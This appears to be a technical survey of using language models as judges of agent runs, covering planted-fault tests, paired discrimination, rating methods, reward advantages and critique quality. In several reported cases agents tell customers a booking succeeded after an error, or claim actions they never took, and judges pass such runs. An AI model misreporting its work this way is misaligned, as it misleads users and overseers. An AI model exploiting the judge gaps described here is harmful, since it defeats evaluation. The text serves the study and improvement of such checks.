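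Human annotators then labelled 200 query-run pairs using the judge's own rubric. Their agreement with GPT-5 was low (kappa = 0.178). The annotators rejected 152 of the pairs, and GPT-5 also rejected 89.5% of those. Krishnan therefore describes the judge as conservative, and attributes most of the disagreement to runs that contain part of the required procedure, which annotators often counted as relevant but GPT-5 scored below 6.

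The same figures also allow a less favourable reading. They imply that GPT-5 accepted about 12 of the 48 pairs that people accepted and 16 of the 152 that people rejected, so more than half of the pairs it accepted were ones that people had rejected. Its raw agreement with people was about 74%, slightly less than the 76% it would have reached by rejecting every pair.

Some of this disagreement may come from an unclear question. If a run cleans an apple and puts it away, and the task is only to put an apple away, the rubric has to specify whether a partial match counts. People may also disagree with each other, as they did over the narrow labels in the study by Gao and colleagues. Testing a tactic judge therefore requires at least two people to label each pair and a comparison of their labels, because otherwise nobody can tell a poor judge from an unclear question.

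The level of detail at which matches are scored can change which method ranks best. *Proced-Mem*, a benchmark that adds tasks on real computer desktops to the household ones, scores matches at a coarse and a fine level. Methods based on visual features ranked first at the coarse level and last at the fine one.

### Programs and coding agents

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) comes closer to the question of tactics, for code. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared pairs of C++ programs that correctly solve the same contest problem and labelled each pair identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. On 100 random pairs, the AUROC between two judges was about 0.85, so they mostly agreed on which pairs were more alike. Jangra and Muresan attribute the remaining disagreement to where each judge drew the line between similar and different.

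A yes-or-no verdict depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between "same" and "different". Jangra and Muresan used cheaper judges to select 7,623 pairs of programs as algorithmically different. A model then labelled every program with its general paradigm, techniques and data structures. In 1,672 of the pairs only the data structures differed, and in 675 all the labels were the same. If the labels are right, a developer who sees a change of data structure as cosmetic would treat about 31% of these "different" pairs as the same. Jangra and Muresan relied on models throughout because good human labels for algorithmic difference are hard to obtain, so their results show how far judges agree with each other but not how often they are right.

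*ISO-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on speeding up vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. It classes each agent's approach as similar to the human engineer's fix, partly similar, or an alternative. On vLLM, the agent TRAE with GPT-5 matched the human approach most often but had the lowest success rate, while Claude Code rarely matched it and had the highest. The pattern reversed on SGLang, where Claude Code never took a similar approach and did badly, and the agents that often followed the human approach succeeded more. On vLLM, therefore, even an accurate verdict of "same tactic as the reference" would have been a poor guide to success.

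## Differences that judges overlook in a run

A judge can overlook a difference between two runs because it never received the line where they differ, or because it received the line but didn't use it. Showing the judge more of each run fixes only the first problem. A developer can tell the two problems apart by planting a known fault in a correct run and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Faults planted in correct runs

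*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this with a simulated customer-support desk. The desk has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the product, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. A fixed script follows the procedure without error. A program creates each faulty run by changing one step of the script and executing the edited version from the start, so every tool result comes from the simulation. Of the 400 runs in the test set, 100 are clean and 300 contain one fault each, with 50 runs for each of six types of fault.

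The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model with about 14 billion parameters. In one setup, it was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault leave that reply unchanged, so the judge had no evidence of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

This judge therefore looks moderately good on recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. But it flagged the clean versions just as often, because it tended to flag runs with certain replies whatever the agent had done. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 cases where the customer already had a refund, and none of the other 50. Recall was highest for types of fault that occur only in refund cases. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software for running the model,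 recall on the four types fell to 20–26%, although the judge's input had not changed.

### Paired discrimination

Paired discrimination corrects for such habits. Write $\tau_i$ for a faulty run, $\tau_i^0$ for its clean original, and $\hat{y}$ for the verdict, which is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 otherwise. For $n$ faulty runs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

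The score is the judge's recall on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean originals. A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 if it flags everything or nothing.

Let $V(\tau)$ be the part of a run that the judge sees. If a fault leaves that part unchanged, the judge receives the same input twice and is equally likely to flag it each time:

$$V(\tau_i) = V(\tau_i^0) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\hat{y}(\tau_i) = 1) = P(\hat{y}(\tau_i^0) = 1) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta] = 0$$

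This holds for any model, however capable, whose verdict depends only on its input. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that work with medical records and calls such faults undetectable in principle.

In a second setup, Mohammadi showed the same model the whole run and told it to check each step. The table gives its paired discrimination in both setups:

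| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Request and reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the order again instead of the policy | no | 0 | +1.00 |
| Fetches the policy for an invented product code | no | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 0 | +1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | yes | +0.66 | +0.96 |
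| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults of the first four types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs is a small sample, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

The second setup changed both what the judge saw and what it had to do, so Mohammadi also varied these separately. When the judge saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its score on the first four types was +0.69. It caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The judge needed to see the steps to detect any of these faults, and the instruction affected how well it used them.

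The invented promises show that a judge can also miss an error that appears in the text of the run. Each faulty reply contained one of four invented sentences. The step-checking judge caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but it caught the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that is mentioned nowhere else. The judge went through all six steps and called the run correct, stating a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

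A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the verdicts mostly had the same mistakes. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, higher than the larger model's, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

Planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 cases, and an automatic checker found that it had stopped too early in 13 of them. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

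### Testing a tactic judge in the same way

The same idea works for tactic verdicts if a developer alters one run in a pair. For example, runs A and B use the same tactic, and the developer deletes A's paging loop to make run C. The judge then compares B with A, and B with C. The verdict should be "same" for the first pair and "different" for the second.

Let $d(X, Y)$ be 1 if the judge answers "different" and 0 if it answers "same". For $n$ such sets of runs:

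$$\Delta_{\text{tactic}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[d(B_i, C_i) - d(B_i, A_i)\right] = 1 - \text{false-match rate} - \text{false-split rate}$$

If the judge answers "different" for 70 of 100 altered pairs but also for 45 of the 100 original pairs, its score is only 0.25. Using B makes this a harder test than comparing A with itself and then with C, because "same" is the obvious answer for two identical texts.

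The developer has to execute the altered code, since otherwise its recorded results won't match its calls. On the twelve-transaction account, a judge could answer "different" just because the totals differ, but it can't do that on the four-transaction account, where all the totals match.

A developer can also work out in advance which differences a judge can't detect. If B lost its loop, it would still make the same calls and get the same results on the four-transaction account, because there is only one page. A judge that sees only calls and results would therefore score zero, and would need the code to do better. Shortening the tool results, as Bouchard and Chauhan do, can cause a similar problem. If the shortened reply omits the number of pages, the judge can't confirm that B read them all.

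### Order, padding and length

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to damage a correct agent run, including wrong arguments, calls to invented tools, missing steps and padding with repeated steps. The judge should prefer the original run each time, whichever is shown first. The paper reports no results for these agent tests, only for similar tests on text answers.

Their labels would also need changes before they could be used to test a judge that compares tactics. Padding a run with repeated lookups makes it worse but doesn't change its tactic, whereas repeating a payment has a real effect. BabelJudge counts swapping one tool for another as damage, but a swap can be as harmless as the different endpoints in A and B.

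In the text tests, Qwen2.5-7B compared 100 pairs of answers per language in both orders:

| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 63% | 67% | 64% | 48% |
| Preferred the padded answer | 7.5% | 25% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

If the judge declared no ties, asking in both orders would have exposed all its errors in English and Hindi, because they were all on pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict. In Swahili, it would have been wrong in both orders on about 8 of the 100 pairs. The padding figures come from only 40 verdicts per language, so 7.5% is three verdicts and 25% is ten.

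*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of whole agent runs and asks a judge to pick the better run in each. In some pairs, the worse run is a natural failure, and in others it is a good run with a small planted fault. A panel of models chose the correct answers, and two people who checked a sample agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task). The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

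Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. A judge that compares two runs has to read both, so it reaches that length sooner than one that scores a single run. Probably few inputs are that long, though, because even in the category with the longest runs, runs average only about 6,500 tokens each.

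The pattern is different when runs are grouped by turns instead of tokens. Language-model judges scored 60.2% on runs of up to 5 turns, 71.8% on runs of 16 to 20, and 65.8% on runs of more than 30. The groups also differ in the kind of task, so neither the token comparison nor the turn comparison isolates the effect of length. Shortening a run may remove the line that distinguishes it from another run.

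Wang and colleagues also report that judges often rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged and preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls to direct answers. Weaker judges credited agents for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. A tactic judge that rewards unchanged retries might treat blindly retrying a payment as equivalent to first checking whether it went through.

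### Rubrics that reduce over-crediting

A judge over-credits a run when it passes a failed one, often because the agent's closing message sounds successful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this by improving the rubric, the written criteria in the judge's prompt. Its method, RubricForge, starts with a generic rubric and has the judge use it to score runs with known outcomes. A model then reads the runs the judge got wrong and revises the rubric. RubricForge keeps the version that leads the judge to verdicts that best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs.

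They tested the result on 62 new runs from τ-bench, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge:

| Rubric | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 2 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 |

This is a one-third reduction in over-crediting, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly a half. The reduction comes from three changed verdicts, and three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the number of failed runs that the judge passed barely changed, from 23 to 22 of 47. The judge performed poorly with either rubric. With the better rubric, it passed 20% of the successful τ-bench runs and 11.5% of the failed ones, a gap of only 8.5 percentage points.

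The three corrected verdicts still show how a rubric can help a judge. In one run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent told the customer how much a downgrade would save but never made the change. The generic judge passed both runs, whereas the new rubric required evidence that the agent had met the request. A rubric for tactics could similarly require the judge to quote the line that determines when each run stops reading payments.

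### Judges that gather their own evidence

A better rubric can't make up for evidence missing from the run, and a larger model may not help either. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a test with 3,808 tool-calling workflows, judges of all sizes levelled off at 77–82% accuracy on hard queries when they had no correct answer to compare with. One response is to let the judge open files, query databases or run code before it decides. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, an early test of this idea, used 55 coding tasks and found such a judge as reliable as its human baseline.

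Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, compared a language-model judge with hand-checkable code on desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The judge could request extra screenshots from the run, while the code read the application's actual state. People assessed the same 120 runs, one per task:

| | Agrees with people on the whole task | Agrees on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
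| Programmatic check | 113 of 120 | 97.3% |
| Language-model judge | 95 of 120 | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a benchmark task has about seven criteria on average, and a wrong verdict on one of them can change the overall result. Many of the judge's errors involved details that are hard to see in a screenshot, such as two values typed into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

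The comparison favours code, because the benchmark leaves out 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. Code can also be wrong, and before repairs the programmatic checks agreed with people on only 85.2% of tasks. Wei and colleagues found many of the bugs by comparing the checks with a language model's verdicts on 450 simple practice tasks. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the check was wrong on 76 of them.

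Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested what tools add when the judge stays the same. Their benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web search, files, databases and office software. For all but the search tasks, the software repeats the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge can then inspect. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Judge and tasks | Without tools | With tools |
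|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, all tasks | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all tasks | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, PostgreSQL databases | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, all tasks | 75.1 | not tested |

A judge that approved every run would score 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successful and failed runs. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5-mini was weak on databases even with tools. At low reasoning effort, the setting shown in the table, it scored lower with tools than Gemini 3 Pro did without them. Its score rose to 76.0 at medium effort, slightly above Gemini's, but fell to 73.8 at high effort, so more reasoning didn't reliably help.

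*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares published and reproduced scores and shows uneven gains from judges that carry out checks. On RM-Bench, one judge that runs code while it reasons scored 83.7, ahead of 73.9 for the best judge without such checks, but the four other judges that carry out checks scored between 50.2 and 66.9. On JudgeBench, two judges without checks slightly outscored all five that had them. Both benchmarks compare finished text answers, so the scores are weak evidence about judges that can inspect what an agent changed. The methods also use different underlying models. Each check takes time, according to the survey, and a judge may check the wrong claim or misread a tool's result.

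### What execution can settle about two runs

A judge with tools could execute the code from two runs on copies of the same account and compare the effects. It could also measure coverage by logging which records each run received. On the twelve-transaction account, the log would show that A and B received all four of last month's payments from roommates, while C received only two. The judge has to choose an account that spans several pages, and even if the results match, the runs could still differ on another account.

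A judge that compares only the final states of two runs can miss a difference in tactic. In Mohammadi's simulation, a full refund without an eligibility check leaves the same final state as a correct refund, although a log of calls would show that the check was missing. For coding runs, Sahoo and colleagues address the same problem by scoring each run partly on whether the agent made steady progress.

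Executing the code also tests only the decisions written in it. Suppose an agent prints the balance, reads it, and sends $250 in the next block. If the judge reruns those blocks on an account with $100, the code will still try to send $250, though the agent might have stopped after reading the balance. Rerunning the agent would test that decision, but the agent might choose a different tactic the second time.

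An execution log can't show what an agent intended. It would be the same whether C's agent forgot about the other pages or chose to skip them, so comparing runs by intent still depends on what the agent wrote.

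## Scalar ratings

A judge can return a number, such as 8 out of 10, instead of a verdict. A program can rank and average numbers, and reinforcement learning needs a number for every run. But the rating depends partly on how the software reads it from the model.

### How a judge produces a number

A language model assigns a probability to every possible token at each position in its output. At the score's position, most of that probability falls on the values of the scale. Software can draw one value at random according to the probabilities, take the most likely value, or compute the expected value, which is the average of all values weighted by their probabilities.

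Suppose a judge rates runs A and C for quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Run C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |

A and C have the same most likely score. If a score is drawn at random for each, A scores higher 52.5% of the time, C scores higher 9% of the time, and the rest are ties. A has the higher expected score.

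Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, rate agent runs by expected value:

$$E_{c,k} = \sum_{v} v \cdot P_{c,k}(v), \qquad R = \text{average of all } E_{c,k}$$

Here $P_{c,k}(v)$ is the probability of the score token for the value $v$ when the judge rates the run on criterion $c$ in the $k$-th call. The run's rating $R$ is the average over all criteria and repeated calls. The judge writes its scores as letters because a two-digit number may take more than one token. The method works best with models whose providers reveal token probabilities, but the paper describes a workaround for other models.

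The same calculation works for a yes-or-no verdict. If SAME counts as 1 and DIFFERENT as 0, the expected value is the probability of SAME. Values of 0.55 and 0.99 both lead to the answer SAME, but at 0.55 the judge was almost as likely to answer DIFFERENT. Neither value measures how often such verdicts are right.

### What "7 out of 10 similar" mixes together

A quality rating measures one run against a standard, so two runs can both earn an 8 with entirely different tactics. Matching quality scores are therefore no evidence of a shared tactic. A similarity rating instead compares the two runs with each other.

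A similarity rating has another problem, because two runs can share steps, a tactic or a result. Suppose a judge's ratings behave like a weighted average of all three. On the four-transaction account, this could happen:

| | Weight | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steps (edit similarity) | 60% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same tactic | 15% | 1 | 0 |
| Same result | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Rating out of 10 | | 7 | 7 |

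Both pairs get a 7, though only one shares a tactic, so no cut-off can separate them. A real judge's weights aren't fixed, so they may also change from one pair to the next. It is better to measure the steps with code, check the results with a test, and ask the judge only about the tactic.

### Ties, bunching and unstable scores

Kwok and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When they used the judge's most likely score, 26.7% of comparisons between a successful run and a failed one were ties.

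In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Two runs each produced a faster query. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs, while the failed run tested its query only on a database it had created itself. The judge's text mentioned this difference, but in phrases like "slightly cleaner", and the judge gave both runs the same score in 88 of 100 repeated calls.

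The same example shows how scores shift between calls. The judge writes a new analysis each time, so even the expected value changes:

| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Using expected values removed the ties, but on the 20-level scale the judge rated the wrong run higher in 23 calls. Developers who prefer no answer to a wrong one might want to keep the ties.

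Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to rate reasoning about programming problems against a detailed rubric. Of 600 sampled ratings logged during training, 573 were full marks.

### Scales, wording and different judges

In Kwok and colleagues' tests, the judge scored the successful run higher in 73.1% of pairs with one score token and 77.5% with 20. The runs were the same, so some of the judge's apparent errors came from the scale.

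Rewording a rubric can have little effect on a judge's scores. *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions about videos. A judge rates each run 0, 1 or 2 on up to five qualities, and the average is rescaled to between 0 and 1. When another model paraphrased the rubric's explanations, the old and new scores correlated at 0.96–0.98 and differed by at most 0.036 on average. But the paraphrase kept the scoring criteria and examples, so the result doesn't cover changes to those, such as replacing "same approach" with "same tactic".

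Different models also use the same scale differently. Three judges rated the same 600 runs without receiving the answer key:

| Judge | Mean, correct answers | Mean, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.922 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5 | 0.856 | 0.501 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.941 | 0.571 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the average run with a wrong answer would fail under Claude and pass under Gemini. Replacing the judge therefore means resetting the pass mark. In training, adding the same amount to every score does no harm, because the group-relative advantage depends only on score differences within the group.

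### When every run gets the same score

For the same reason, a judge that gives every run in a group the same score doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier group of A, B, C and a run that didn't filter by month, the rewards on the four-transaction account were 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the judge adds 0.7 to each, the mean also rises by 0.7 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are still +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for the fourth run.

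Han and colleagues prove a version of this for a more complicated reward. They train a planner, a model that writes reasoning, while a second model with fixed weights uses the reasoning to produce the answer. Let $q_i$ be the second model's chance of success with reasoning $i$, and $q_0$ its chance without any. The judge's score multiplies the improvement, $q_i - q_0$. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score $c$, between 0 and 1, the expected reward is:

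$$\tfrac{1}{2}q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q_i - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)$ is a positive constant. The reward therefore ranks the reasoning by $q_i$ alone. With $q_0 = 0.3$, four attempts might get these rewards:

| Chance of success | Reward if c = 1 | Reward if c = 0.5 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
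| 0.8 | 0.650 | 0.525 | +1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.375 | +0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.225 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.075 | −1.34 |

The advantages are the same as if the reward were simply the chance of success.

This matters even when some scores differ. If 95.5% of scores are full marks and the rest are spread at random, about 83% of groups of four will contain only full marks.

Han and colleagues compared three rewards for training a planner on programming problems. The system solved 52.3% of the benchmark problems when the reward used only test results, 51.5% when it also included the judge, and 54.9% when a model trained to score reasoning replaced the judge. The lemma explains why the judge didn't help, but not the slight drop, which may be chance. The trained scorer had learned from sound reasoning and copies of it with planted errors. On new maths problems, it scored the sound version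 higher in 99% of comparisons, although the errors were of the same kinds as in its training.

### How tiny differences become large advantages

Nearly constant scores can do more harm than constant ones. Suppose A, B, C and a second copy of A all pass the test, and the judge happens to give C 0.81 and the others 0.80. The mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so C gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The advantages would be the same if C had scored 1 and the others 0. Training would strengthen C's single-page reading because of a random difference of 0.01.

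The variant that Chen and colleagues used on AppWorld skips dividing by the standard deviation, so C would get +0.01 and the others about −0.003. The direction is still wrong, but the effect is tiny. Another safeguard is to add a small constant to the standard deviation. A constant of 0.01 would reduce C's advantage to +0.52, but 0.000001, which is enough to avoid dividing by zero, would barely reduce it.

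Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, replace the division with ranks. Their method, T²-GRPO, trains an agent to talk with simulated dementia patients. Some rewards measure how much a patient's distress or resistance changes after each reply, and these are often zero for most of the group. For $N$ runs, the centred rank is:

$$\text{CRank}(x_i) = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{rank}(x_i) - 1}{N - 1} - 1$$

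Centred rank turns the highest score into +1 and the lowest into −1, and tied runs share the middle of the ranks they occupy. If nine of ten runs score 0 and one scores 1, the usual formula gives +3.00 to the one and −0.33 to the others, while centred rank gives +1.00 and −0.11. The penalty on the tied runs falls by two-thirds here, although Song and colleagues say the method avoids penalising them. The change raised a judge's rating of the trained agent's caregiving quality from 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

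Ranks don't protect against noise either, because scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 get the same ranks as 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A developer could instead score one run several times to see how much its rating varies, then treat runs whose scores differ by less than that as tied.

### Finer scales, repeated calls and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues measured three ways to improve ratings, using pairs drawn from 200 Terminal-Bench runs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the successful run scored higher:

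| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| One call to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| One criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected format, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. An April post about the method by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gives a pairwise accuracy of 78.9%, where guessing would score 50%.

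Averaging $K$ independent calls divides the variance of the score by $K$ but leaves any bias unchanged. If a judge consistently overlooks C's missing loop, sixteen calls only make its high rating of C more stable. Repetition also takes more compute. A judge that used the most likely score needed sixteen calls to match the accuracy of a single call scored by expected value, and 5.5% of its comparisons were still ties.

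Better ratings help a developer choose among runs. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks on a single attempt, and choosing the best-rated of five attempts raised this to 86.5%. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%, so using the ratings achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. A developer can use them to judge which run is more likely to have succeeded, but not whether two runs share a tactic.

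Finer scores are riskier in training because expected values rarely tie, so nearly every group produces non-zero advantages, even when its scores differ only by noise. Finer scores can still help when every answer in a group is wrong and the test result gives the model nothing to learn from. Kwok and colleagues added ratings of the reasoning to the reward for this reason, and Qwen3-8B then reached the same accuracy on maths problems in about 10% fewer training steps.

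### Scoring against milestones

Milestones give a rating a clearer basis. An and colleagues write three to seven milestones for each question. Each specifies evidence that a run must obtain, but not how to obtain it. For example, "Use the OCR tool to read the model code" becomes "Read the model code on the bezel as CF-19". The judge marks each milestone as covered, partly covered, incorrect or missing. It then rates whether the agent understood the task, found the evidence, read it correctly, searched far enough, and reasoned soundly from what it found.

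For the roommate task, the milestones could be to identify the roommates from the contact list, read all their payments, keep last month's, and add them up. A and B would get full marks despite their different endpoints. On the four-transaction account, C might get 2 for every quality except searching far enough, where it would get 0 because it never checked for another page. Its total would be 0.8, and the separate marks would show where it lost points.

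Two runs with different tactics can both score 1.0, because the method deliberately accepts any route to the evidence. Two perfect scores therefore do not show that the runs used the same tactic. When runs miss milestones, comparing which ones each run missed can reveal a difference.

An and colleagues tested whether the judge relies on evidence. They wrote runs that confidently stated the correct answer without any observations, and these scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for real runs. When they deleted all the evidence for one milestone from a real run, the score fell by 0.41 on average, but in 27% of cases the judge didn't lower its mark for that milestone. Milestones can also give away the answer, as "CF-19" might, which could explain part of the gap between runs with correct and wrong answers.

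### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so ratings by people are a better check. In An and colleagues' test, the three judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.83–0.86. When two of the authors rated 100 runs by hand, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.77. The correlation was only 0.39 for understanding the task, because nearly all runs got full marks and the few exceptions determined the correlation.

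Song and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B, the judge used in training, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 2,000 conversations. The two models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.85–0.91 for the rewards that cover a whole conversation. The researchers also compared a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, with people on 400 pairs of replies. Its preference matched the majority of three annotators on 81.3% of the pairs, and its score differences had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human votes. In 51 of the 75 mismatches, most annotators saw a tie where the judge preferred one reply, and in the other 24 the judge preferred the opposite reply. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.52), so some mismatches may not be judging errors.

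High correlations can also hide disagreement about the comparisons that matter in training. Suppose two judges rate two runs of each of ten tasks. They agree on which tasks went better but reverse the order of the two runs within every task. Their rank correlation over all twenty runs is still 0.98, though they disagree on every comparison that a group-relative advantage would use. Song and colleagues' correlations seem to pool conversations from 200 scenarios, so they don't show that the two judges would train an agent in the same way.

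Song and colleagues also examined the 200 conversations on which the two judges' total scores differed most. In 42% of these, the caregiver had mixed two communication strategies, and the judges disagreed about whether the mixture suited the patient. This was the closest the judges came to judging tactics.

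## Written critiques

A low rating for run C doesn't tell a developer what to fix, but a critique can. A good critique of C, written with run A as the reference, might read:

> C requests only the first page of transactions, so it can leave payments out of the total when an account has several pages. A keeps requesting pages until one is empty, and C could do the same with a loop.

It identifies where the two runs part, why that matters and what to change.

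### How critiques become training signals

The simplest use of a critique is to show it to a model. An agent can read it before trying the task again, a memory system can store it as a lesson, or another model can use it to rewrite the agent's prompt.

Critiques can also help select training data. A developer might discard every run in which a judge reports that the agent left pages unread. A bare verdict could also be used to filter runs, but reading a sample of critiques lets the developer check that the filter removes runs for the right reason.

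The third use of critiques is to label particular steps. A verdict on the whole of C penalises its correct contact search along with its incomplete reading of payments, while a critique can fault only the reading. The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) predicts what will follow an agent's latest action, judges whether the action was optimal, and if not, writes one sentence on how to improve it.

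An agent can also be trained on the text of step labels. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert model marks each wrong action in an agent's run, explains the mistake and supplies a better action. The agent then learns to write the explanation and correction itself, and after training it works without a critic.

### Four faulty critiques of run C

| Failure | Critique of C against A | Problem |
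|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, wrong reason | "The tactics differ because C makes fewer requests than A." | B also makes fewer requests than A, yet uses A's tactic. |
| Real fault, wrong step | "C misses payments because its last step adds them up incorrectly." | The sum is right for the payments that C read. The fault is in the reading. |
| Invented fault | "C doesn't filter by month." | C has the same filter as A. |
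| True but useless | "C could have been more thorough." | It gives no hint of what to change. |

A model that followed this advice when revising C might add pointless requests, rewrite a correct sum, or filter by month twice. The last critique would not tell the model what to change. To prevent such remarks, the critic's prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) asks for one or two suggestions based on the official score and forbids praise.

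A judge's wrong reasons are easy to miss when its verdict is right, because a test of verdicts counts the case as a success. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split people's reasons for preferring one chat answer over another into separate points, and measured how many of those points 19 models also raised. In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right answer, but only o3 checked the lengths. o3-mini credited the answer for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading and for using emoji.

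Over the whole test, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its match with people's reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models found only about 40% of the reasons people gave. A missing reason is not always an error, because each model could list only a fixed number, such as five, and may have chosen other good ones.

### Counsel: what people thought of 1,131 critiques

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people accept critiques of agent runs. The runs covered 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench's online shop and 50 data-science tasks from the DA-Code benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B were the agents for the shop tasks, and only Qwen3-235B did the data-science tasks.

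The judges were Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, which was run at both low and high reasoning effort. A judge assessed each step separately, seeing everything up to that step but nothing after it. It wrote a critique, then stated whether the step contained an error.

Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, reviewed the flagged steps in the 225 runs where any judge had reported an error. They could see the whole run and labelled each flag "spot on", "poor reasoning but correct location" or "should not have flagged". All three labelled the same 15 runs first and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.78). They then divided up the rest, spending about 20 minutes on each shop run and 30 on each data-science run.

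| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right step, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
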